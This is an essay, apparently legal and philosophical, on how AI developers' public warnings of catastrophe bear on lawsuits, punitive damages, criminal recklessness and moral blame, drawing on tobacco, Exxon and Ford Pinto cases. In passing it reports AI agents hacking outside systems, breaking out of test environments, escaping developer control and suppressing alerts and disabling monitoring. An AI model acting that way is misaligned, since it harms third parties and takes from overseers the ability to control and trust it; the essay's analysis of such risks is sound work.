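A developer's warning is much like the email. It rarely proves *knowledge* in the Code's sense, because Amodei's 25% is far below practical certainty. Common Dreams reported that Matthew Platkin, the nonprofits' lawyer and a former attorney general of New Jersey, accuses the companies of "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". He means that they know about the risk, which is the awareness the Code requires for recklessness.

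### Why a company's own words are admissible

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. That reason doesn't apply when a plaintiff quotes the defendant company, because the company made the statement itself and can call its executives to explain what they meant.

For a warning to be used against a company, the speaker must have been speaking for the company. Amodei clearly speaks for Anthropic. It is less clear whether Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, does. Federal courts admit what an employee says about his own area of work while he still has the job. California's courts, where the nonprofits sued, generally require proof that he had authority to speak for his employer.

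Under California's evidence rules, a company whose warning is quoted in part can respond by introducing the rest of what the speaker said on the subject. Anthropic would presumably point out that Amodei also gave AI a three in four chance of going well, which the Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News).

Free speech protections are not much of an obstacle to using a company's warnings as evidence against it. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment lets prosecutors use a defendant's words as evidence of motive or intent. A court could consider a company's warning when deciding whether the company had acted recklessly in something else it did, though it couldn't punish the company for publishing the warning.

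An executive might say that he never believed his own warnings and made them to impress investors or legislators. If a jury believed him, he would have a defence to recklessness, but he would also have admitted misleading the public.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four groups sued on 12 November: Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The defendants are seven legal entities belonging to five developers. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two belonging to SpaceX Super Intelligence, Elon Musk's AI business.

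Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents from 2026. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then quote leaders or documents from all five developers.

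| Developer | What the plaintiffs quote | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, and a February 2015 blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Altman wrote the post before he and others founded OpenAI that December |
| Anthropic | Amodei's 25%, and the company's statement to investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | The 25% is about AI in general, not Anthropic's models |
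| SpaceX | Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", and his 2023 remark that it could destroy civilisation | The 2014 remark is nine years older than his AI company |
| Google | A Google DeepMind paper that says human-level AI is plausible by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity" | The paper is mostly about how to prevent such harm |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement of concerns about cyberattacks, biological weapons and keeping control of superintelligence | Zuckerberg names no probability and predicts no disaster |

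The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the danger is real, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" and that independent experts agree. They also use the statements to show that the companies know about it. They allege that the companies know their systems don't consistently behave as intended and know of no reliable way to control them.

According to Nagle's *Just the Docs*, the suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use this law to enforce others, since a business that breaks another law is also competing unfairly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence,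 and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs mainly accuse the companies of creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The standard example is a factory that poisons a town's air. The plaintiffs also cite California's policies of promoting safe AI development and protecting computers from intruders, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). They add that under a California law, a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

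California courts don't generally require proof of intent, or even carelessness, under the Unfair Competition Law. So the plaintiffs may not need to prove recklessness, and the warnings may matter more as evidence that the danger exists. What the companies knew could still matter to the nuisance theory. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint inside old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. The evidence of their knowledge included a 1900 Sherwin-Williams publication reporting that lead paint could poison a house's inhabitants. AI executives have already stated their views in public warnings, which the nonprofits can cite.

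They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the lawsuit. They separately ask it to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Bot Mutiny reported that by 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so the companies' answers weren't due until mid-December at the earliest.

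### Suing before the disaster

Kang (2026) asked in September whether anyone could sue to stop an existential threat before it happened. The question was hypothetical, but people had already tried this with another technology. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court said a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

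The collider's builders had published studies explaining why it was safe. The AI companies have warned that their own field is dangerous, so it will be harder for them to dismiss the nonprofits' fears as speculation. The nonprofits sued in a state court, which doesn't have to follow the federal rules on who may sue. They still have to show that they lost money or property, and they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the resources weren't spent on the lawsuit itself.

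Courts can order a business to stop before anyone is hurt. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine at Wilsonville and made the company dig up the waste, although state regulators had issued permits. Experts had testified that the ground was likely to sink and release the chemicals. One judge added that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a court can step in. By that reasoning, even a small chance of extinction from AI might justify an order. But nobody can describe an AI catastrophe in as much detail as the Wilsonville experts, who could explain how the chemicals would escape and whose wells they would reach.

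Judges may also doubt that freezing AI development is their job. California's courts can turn down an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complicated economic policy, and freezing an industry worth trillions of dollars would surely qualify. The judge would have to decide repeatedly which systems are "more capable" than others. Some courts have refused to extend nuisance law to lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson for that reason.

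Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for the order they want. He points out that nobody can predict exactly how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that society allows them because people can monitor and limit the risks. This is a fair objection to treating incomplete understanding as a complete lack of control, but it is less convincing for agents that have already broken out of their test environments. An order would also bind only the five developers in court, so rivals in China could carry on.

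### Warnings beside assurances

The state's lawsuit avoids several of these problems because it concerns past events. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for court orders, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

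In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure conditions. He uses the warnings to argue that the attack at issue was foreseeable and the assurances to argue that OpenAI misled people. He also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

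Warning of a danger and then claiming to have it under control is more damaging to a company than a warning alone, because the claim gives people a reason to stop worrying. If the claim is false, hearing it left them worse off. Bonta can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its engineers did, and a court is much more used to judging that than whether AI will end the world.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to say that the attack was unforeseeable.

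### Punitive damages and Weil's proposal

Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also trace the wrongdoing to an officer, director or managing agent. A warning from the chief executive helps with that, because it shows that the company's leaders knew of the risk.

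General knowledge of a danger may not be enough, however. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto burst into flames when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old boy. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel tank, and its managers could have fixed it for a few dollars a car. A plaintiff suing an AI company would want similar evidence, such as a test in which a model evaded a particular safeguard and an email about what a better one would cost. A company's essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI would add little to such evidence.

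David Sacks thinks ordinary liability law is enough. After Amodei's September essay, he told the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reported. Its columnist, though no admirer of Sacks, agreed that liability was a key issue because big technology companies have long left others to pay for the damage they cause.

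Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, shares that concern but thinks current law can't deal with the worst cases. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* on AXRP, he estimated that insurance policies currently stop at about $10 billion. A company therefore has little financial reason to avoid harms above that amount.

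Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system causes a modest amount of damage, and its developer should have realised that releasing it carried, to use Weil's own probabilities, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion. The expected death toll is 100 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. Weil would spread that sum over the accidents that victims can sue for, charging most where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have prevented a catastrophe.

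Current law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they should be available without either, because a careful company can still impose a large risk. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A victim who won $10 million in compensation could therefore expect less than $100 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of $81 billion. Courts have sometimes counted the harm that might have happened as well as the harm that did, but Weil's proposal would require them to go much further.

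At present, a developer that has publicly described the danger is easier to punish than one that kept quiet, because it can't deny that it knew. Weil's plan would make both pay according to the risk they took. Warnings would still be evidence of how large that risk was, since a jury would want to know what the developer should have thought at the time. But if a developer had said nothing, the same evidence could come from rivals, experts and test results.

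### Prosecuting executives

Some critics want criminal penalties as well as damages. A writer argued in a September 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams that executives should face prison if AI causes a serious accident, such as car crashes after a system hacks into a city's traffic controls. He compared the executives to drunk drivers and wanted state prosecutors to bring the cases, because he didn't trust Trump's Justice Department to act in the public interest.

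California's treatment of drunk drivers shows how a warning can prove recklessness. When a driver is convicted of drunk driving, the judge must tell him that it is extremely dangerous to human life and that he could be charged with murder if he does it again and kills someone. If he does, prosecutors can use the warning to show that he knew the danger. An executive's essays about the dangers of AI seem to show the same kind of knowledge.

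Drunk driving is a crime even when the driver gets home safely, because legislators decided that the risk was never worth taking, but they have made no such decision about training AI models. Many states do punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Model Penal Code includes such an offence, though California has no general version of it. In states that have one, a prosecutor might charge an executive before any disaster, but she would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

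Ford's history suggests that using a company's warnings as evidence against it would be difficult. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls burned to death in a Pinto in 1978. The main issue at trial was whether the company had done enough to recall the car and warn its owners in the weeks before the crash, and the jury acquitted it in 1980. Ford had lost Grimshaw's civil case over the same model in 1978. A prompt warning to owners would have counted in Ford's favour in Indiana, because they could have stopped driving the car.

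### From a warning to recklessness

A developer's strongest answer to the charge of recklessness is probably that the risk was justified. The commentary to the Model Penal Code gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance of survival. The surgeon knows the danger but isn't reckless. A developer could similarly argue that building AI is humanity's best chance if others will build it anyway and its own involvement makes the outcome safer.

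To test whether continuing lowers the total risk, let *R* be the chance that rivals cause a catastrophe if the developer stops, and *R′* the chance that they cause one if it continues. Let *r* be the chance that the developer's own systems cause one. For small probabilities, continuing lowers the total risk if *r* + *R′* is less than *R*. With invented numbers, if *R* were 10%, *R′* 8% and *r* 1%, continuing would reduce the total risk from 10% to about 9%.

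Even then, the argument wouldn't justify everything the developer does. Suppose three more months of testing would halve the risk from its own systems to 0.5% without changing how its rivals behave. Skipping the tests would add half a percentage point of risk and make nobody safer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that added risk amounts to 40 million deaths on average. The developer has to justify each risky decision, such as releasing a particular model with particular safeguards, not just its existence as a company.

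The company would also have to show that it couldn't have had the same good influence more safely, for example by staying a step behind the most advanced models or by slowing down together with its rivals. Slowing down together is legally risky. According to Bot Mutiny, another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. That risk could justify not coordinating without the government's permission, but it doesn't justify skipping tests.

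A developer's part in the AI race may also weaken a necessity defence. Under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person who does something harmful to prevent a greater harm can usually plead necessity, but not against a charge of recklessness if he was reckless in creating the emergency. Prosecutors would argue that a company that raced to the front of the field and pushed its competitors to go faster had helped to create the emergency it was citing.

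All of this depends on how rivals would have behaved if the company had stopped, which nobody can observe. In a moral argument, that uncertainty is a reason to distrust a company that judges its own case. In court, it often helps the company. A prosecutor has to disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt, and a plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the criminal one and the one for ordinary civil claims. A developer might therefore escape a finding of recklessness without showing that it had made the world safer.

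The warnings don't settle whether the risk was substantial either. The Code sets no minimum percentage, and a small chance of killing everyone could easily be enough. But a court would ask about the risk that the defendant's own conduct created. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, including what his rivals and governments do, so the plaintiffs can't simply attribute all of it to Anthropic.

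A general warning does not show what caused an injury. If an engineered virus killed thousands of people, the victims' families would have to prove that someone made it with help from a particular company's model, and perhaps that the person couldn't have got the same help from a textbook. The company's records would be more useful for proving this than its public warnings.

### Does punishing candour teach silence?

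If plaintiffs quote executives' warnings, company lawyers have a reason to tell executives to stop giving them. Tobacco companies went further and had their lawyers supervise scientific research, partly to keep damaging results out of court. A company might even avoid looking for dangers so that it had nothing to admit. Society would then lose information it needs to regulate AI.

So far the executives haven't stopped issuing warnings. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies again called for stricter rules on 30 November, two weeks after California sued. But two weeks is a short time, and lawsuits are probably least likely to discourage essays about the future of humanity, because these bring the companies attention and political influence.

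Detailed accident reports are easier to use against a company than general warnings. Bonta quotes some of OpenAI's own findings against it, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI may have had something to hide, or it may have expected anything it handed over to be used in the next complaint.

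Existing law encourages some disclosure. A manufacturer that says nothing about a danger can face a claim for failure to warn, and a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks. California courts don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety measures that the defendant took after an accident, because otherwise companies might hesitate to take them. That rule would help OpenAI keep the safeguards it added after the Hugging Face attack from being used to prove negligence. It doesn't cover warnings given before an accident, and many courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the safety measures.

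Compulsory reporting is a better solution, because a company can't protect itself by keeping quiet if the law requires it to report. California's transparency law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts the incident reports from public records requests but doesn't generally stop plaintiffs from using them. Lau and colleagues report that the House bill Lori Trahan is rewriting would expand incident reporting nationally. They also describe a business group's proposal to combine mandatory reporting with rules on AI liability.

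Aviation rules offer stronger protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the US aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish them unless they reveal an accident or a crime. Congress has also barred anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue the airline and prove what happened with witnesses, flight recordings and wreckage.

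A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's incident reports out of damages suits while leaving it fully liable for the incidents. That would protect the disclosures that engineers and regulators most need, but victims would have to find the evidence elsewhere. Public warnings need less protection, because test results and internal messages would better prove most of what the warnings could add to a plaintiff's case. A company that fears its warnings being used in court can also reduce that risk by taking the precautions they call for.

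## Is a developer that warns less to blame than one that stays silent?

A developer that has warned of a danger is easier to sue than one that kept quiet, because a plaintiff can quote the warning. But the developer that warned doesn't necessarily deserve more blame. Companies may stay silent for very different reasons. One may be just as worried as the developer that spoke up, another may have avoided looking into the danger, and another may honestly think its product is safe.

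### Five developers

Suppose that five companies can all build the same powerful model with the same safeguards.

- The *candid* developer believes that its work could cause a catastrophe, warns everyone and keeps building.
- The *secretive* developer believes the same thing, tells the public that there is little to worry about, and keeps building.
- The *incurious* developer suspects that the danger is serious, avoids the tests that would show it, and keeps building.
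- The *optimistic* developer has looked at the evidence, sincerely thinks the danger small, and keeps building.
- The *restrained* developer believes what the candid one does and gives the same warning, but won't build the model until it can show that the safeguards are good enough.

A company can warn the public and still hold back some of its concerns. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that many executives choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Neither man gave figures, but if they are right, some developers that look candid are partly secretive, because they believe the risk is worse than they have told the public.

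### Building what one believes to be dangerous

Suppose two doctors prescribe the same drug and it kills both patients. One had misread a chart and thought the drug was safe. The other thought it had a one in four chance of killing her patient, and prescribed it because the manufacturer was paying her. Nearly everyone would blame the paid doctor more, since she understood the reason not to prescribe the drug and prescribed it anyway. The candid developer seems to resemble the paid doctor, and the optimistic developer the one who misread the chart.

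According to Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026), Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that OpenAI had not grappled with "the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic was actively ignoring them. By the standard we apply to the doctors, that would make Anthropic the worse of the two.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen takes this idea further than most people would. In "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004), he argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. If she is ignorant because she didn't check the chart, Rosen asks whether she knew she ought to check it. If she didn't know, the same question arises about that ignorance. He thinks she is to blame only if these questions lead back to something she did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, the optimistic developer may not be to blame.

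But the candid developer may not be acting against its own judgment, because someone can believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe without believing that they shouldn't build it. Amodei thinks AI is very dangerous and also thinks Anthropic should build it, because of what would happen if only less careful companies did. If he is wrong about that, he has misjudged what the danger justifies, whereas the optimistic developer has misjudged how large the danger is. The paid doctor made neither mistake, so the comparison with her fits only a developer that warns, privately concludes that it should stop, and builds anyway for the money.

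The candid developer still has less excuse than the optimistic one in one important respect. It knows how much depends on its reasoning, so it ought to check that reasoning very carefully, especially since the conclusion is so profitable.

Optimism can be profitable too. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He worries that she may not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has survived many storms, trusts in Providence and talks himself into a sincere belief that she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

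Sincere optimism should therefore reduce a developer's blame only if the developer investigated the risks as thoroughly as it would have with nothing to gain. This standard is harder to meet the more its rivals publish about the danger. If several well-informed competitors say that a technology might kill everyone, a company that disagrees needs to know why they are wrong.

### The locked diary

Warning the public does not add to the blame a developer deserves for building AI. If its chief executive had written the same words in a private diary, the company would have known just as much about the danger and taken the same risk. Publishing them lets everyone else see what the company believes.

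After a disaster, people would find it easy to condemn a developer that had publicly warned of the risk. If another developer had recorded its concerns only in a diary that nobody had found, people might assume that it had made an innocent mistake. They could judge only by the evidence they had, but they would be wrong.

A public warning shows that a developer knew of the risk, which gives other people reason to be more confident that it is to blame. The aggravation claim needs correcting because it treats the warning itself as making the developer more blameworthy. A developer that warns may be more to blame than an optimistic one, because it knew more. It is no more to blame than one that knew of the risk and kept it secret, though its blame is easier to prove.

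Warning may sometimes add to a developer's blame. An executive who has to defend a 25% estimate in interviews will probably think about the risk harder than one who never mentions it, so he may come to know more about it. A company may also attach promises to its warnings, such as a promise to stop if its safeguards fall behind. If people rely on that promise, breaking it would be an extra wrong that a company with no public commitments can't commit. But the blame would be for breaking the promise, which the company could have kept.

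### Avoiding the tests

The incurious developer hopes to benefit from not knowing about a danger. Courts have long refused to reward *wilful ignorance*, which means avoiding such knowledge so as not to have to act on it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly possessing the drug, on the theory that he had deliberately avoided finding out.

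The Supreme Court later defined willful blindness more narrowly. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, it required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer would meet both conditions if it canceled a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons because it expected to find that the model can. A developer that never thought of the test might be careless, but it would not be willfully blind.

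Wilful ignorance may still be less bad than knowledge. In "Contrived Ignorance" (1999), the legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes two characters, the fox and the ostrich. The fox has decided to do wrong and avoids learning the details so that he will have an excuse. The ostrich avoids the truth because she can't face it. Luban thinks the fox is as bad as someone who knows. The ostrich is a harder case, because she might have stopped if she had known.

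At an AI company, a fox might tell the safety team to report its worst findings only by telephone, and release the model whatever they are. An ostrich might keep postponing the tests because she dreads having to cancel the launch. Outsiders might be unable to tell the two apart for years.

In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch, another legal philosopher, argues that whether wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge depends on how seriously the person breached a duty to find out. A driver who doesn't look in the boot because a gangster has threatened her has a partial excuse, while one who doesn't look because he wants the fee has none. This counts heavily against the incurious developer, because a catastrophe would be far worse than a load of marijuana, the tests cost little compared with training, and often nobody but the developer can run them before release.

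Some people have good reasons not to know something. Deborah Hellman's "Willfully Blind for Good Reason" (2009) gives the example of a defence lawyer who doesn't ask whether her client is guilty, because knowing might stop her from defending him properly. A developer could similarly decline to test whether its model can design a particular virus, since the test might produce the recipe. But that would be a reason to have a secure government laboratory run the test, and the incurious developer doesn't want anyone to run it.

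A more serious difficulty is that Jewell could have settled the matter by opening the compartment, whereas no test will tell a developer whether AI is going to cause a catastrophe. A developer can only avoid learning smaller facts, such as whether a particular model deceives its testers. Those facts wouldn't make it certain, but it is still not innocent if it avoids them, because a company that suspects enough to avoid checking already knows that it is taking a risk.

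A developer that doesn't test its models also harms others, because regulators, rivals building similar models, and the hospitals and power companies that have to prepare for attacks could all use the results. If a developer tests its models but hides the results, they are at least in its files, where a subpoena or a whistleblower might expose them.

### Concealment by oil and tobacco companies

People who create a danger usually understand it better than those exposed to it, which is the basis of a duty to disclose. Someone who hides a danger takes away other people's chance to protect themselves, in addition to any wrong they do by creating it.

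ExxonMobil is a good example because researchers have compared its scientists' predictions with what happened. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that scientists at Exxon and later ExxonMobil made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them accurately predicted the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming a decade, and they were as accurate as the forecasts of academic and government scientists.

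In public, Exxon emphasised doubt, as did Mobil, which merged with it in 1999. In 1997 Mobil ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* that called climate science too uncertain to justify a mandatory plan of action. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew and misled people. It has a partial defence, because its scientists published many of their results in journals, where specialists could read them. But voters and most legislators read newspapers, and the advertisements were aimed at them.

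The tobacco companies concealed more. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of American newspapers, saying that they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to cooperate with researchers. The US government sued them in 1999, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for about half a century about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, the harm from secondhand smoke and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

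Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did wrong by deceiving the public, in addition to selling their products. Some smokers would have quit earlier if the companies had been honest, and governments might have acted earlier on tobacco and carbon dioxide. An AI company that believed AI risked catastrophe but denied it would be deceiving legislators in the same way. A developer that warns candidly does not commit this additional wrong.

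In October 1999, the tobacco company Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. It later supported a law giving the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, which Congress passed in 2009, while rivals complained that the rules would protect Marlboro's lead in the market. Philip Morris behaved better by ending its denials, but few people think the admission excused the cigarettes it sold afterwards, even though smokers, unlike people facing an AI catastrophe, could avoid the danger.

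Philip Morris had also admitted only some of the dangers of its products. Judge Kessler still ruled against it in 2006, partly for marketing "light" cigarettes that it knew were no safer. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, agrees with Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, that AI executives' warnings draw attention away from present harms, and adds data centres to the list of those harms. A company can't satisfy a duty to disclose one danger by being frank about another. A developer that warns of catastrophe deserves credit for it only to the extent that it is equally open about the harms its models already cause.

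### What a warning is worth

Warnings also matter for their effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without a certain developer, and that its work raises the chance by three percentage points. If it warns, governments and other companies take precautions that lower the chance by two points.

| Developer | Effect of its work | Effect of its warning | Chance of catastrophe |
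|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | +3 | −2 | 11% |
| Secretive, incurious or optimistic | +3 | 0 | 13% |
| Restrained | 0 | −2 | 8% |

The candid developer leaves the world two points safer than a silent one would, which is a real achievement. But it also leaves the world one point more dangerous than if it had never existed, and three points more dangerous than if it had warned people and held back. Since it could have warned people without building, the safety gained from its warning doesn't excuse the danger added by its building, just as donating to a road safety charity doesn't excuse drunk driving.

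The charity comparison is slightly unfair. The people the drunk driver hits are unlikely to be the ones his donation saved, whereas a global catastrophe would threaten everybody. If a developer's warning lowered the danger by more than its work raised it, everyone would be safer overall, and it would be hard to say whom the company had wronged. With these numbers, though, the warning lowers the danger by less than the work raises it.

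A candid developer would probably reply that people listen to it only because it builds the most advanced models, so its warning would count for less if it held back. Suppose its warning lowers the chance of catastrophe by *b* percentage points if it builds and by *h* points if it holds back. The chance is then 13 − *b* if it builds and 10 − *h* if it holds back, so building is safer only if *b* − *h* is greater than 3. In the example *b* is 2, so building can't be safer even if nobody would listen to a company that held back. If *b* were 5 and *h* were 1, building would be safer, with a chance of 8% rather than 9%.

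So the reply works only if warnings are extremely effective and most of their effect depends on the company being a leading developer. The record since 2023 doesn't suggest that. Governments have done fairly little in response to many warnings from leading companies. Retired scientists and people who resign, such as Coxon, have also received a lot of attention without building anything.

The sum should also include any harm the warning does by attracting investors, as Salon suspects it may. If their money raised the danger by 2.5 percentage points, the candid developer's total would be 13.5%, higher than the silent developers' total. The developer wouldn't be to blame for an effect it couldn't have foreseen, but investors' enthusiasm is fairly easy to foresee.

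### Where the rankings part

How the five developers compare depends on which of these considerations determines blame.

| Blame depends on | Most to blame | | Least to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger a developer knowingly runs | Candid and secretive | Incurious, then optimistic | Restrained |
| Hiding what others need to know | Secretive | Incurious | Candid, optimistic and restrained |
| The danger it adds, on the invented numbers | Secretive, incurious and optimistic | Candid | Restrained |

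If Sarch is right about wilful ignorance, the incurious developer moves up to join the candid and secretive ones in the top row.

In this table, the candid developer is never more to blame than the secretive one. Both know the same things and do the same work, but only the candid one tells the people it endangers. So a company that warns is less to blame than one that stays silent to hide what it believes. This could change if the warning did more harm than good, or if the company issued it only to raise money.

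The restrained developer is never more to blame than any of the others, which is easy to forget when a company compares itself only with its worst rival.

People who think blame depends on awareness will judge the candid developer more harshly than the optimistic one, while people who look at results will judge the optimistic one more harshly. Both may be partly right, because they are assessing different acts, building and warning. The optimistic developer is less to blame for building, if it really did investigate. The candid developer has done something useful by warning, and the optimistic one has done nothing comparable, though it had no reason to think it should.

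Being less worried can reduce a company's blame. This might seem perverse, but a company can't decide to have a sincere and well-supported belief. It can only decide how carefully to look at the risks, and looking carefully may make it much more worried.

### Hypocrites who admit it

Most people don't rank developers by principle, and many see executives who warn of a danger while creating it as hypocrites. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and two colleagues proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong gives listeners the impression that the speaker doesn't commit it, so a speaker who does commit it has won approval by deception.

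The researchers tested this in five online studies. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read stories about behaviour such as cheating in a chemistry exam and taking drugs to run faster. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they had no information about what the character did. In the next study, condemning the behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

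In the third study, characters did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally. On a 100-point scale, participants rated those who had condemned it beforehand (hypocrites) about 32, those who had falsely denied doing it (liars) 36, and those who had said nothing 45. In an informal replication with 338 people, hypocrites again scored well below silent wrongdoers (35 against 47), but the comparison between hypocrites and liars was inconclusive. The replication had too few participants to detect a difference as small as the original one.

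The fourth study comes closest to the case of AI developers. Its "honest hypocrites" condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally bad behaviour didn't help, so confession seems to work by correcting the false impression that the speaker avoids the behaviour they condemn.

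AI developers are honest hypocrites in one sense, since everybody knows that OpenAI builds AI. If people judged them as they judged the characters in the study, a candid developer would do no better or worse than a silent one. But the public can't easily see how careful a company is, and the first two studies suggest that people may take a warning as a sign of care, perhaps more readily than they would believe a company that called itself careful. A developer that warns of catastrophe and cuts corners on security would then give a false impression of its care, although it had never denied building AI.

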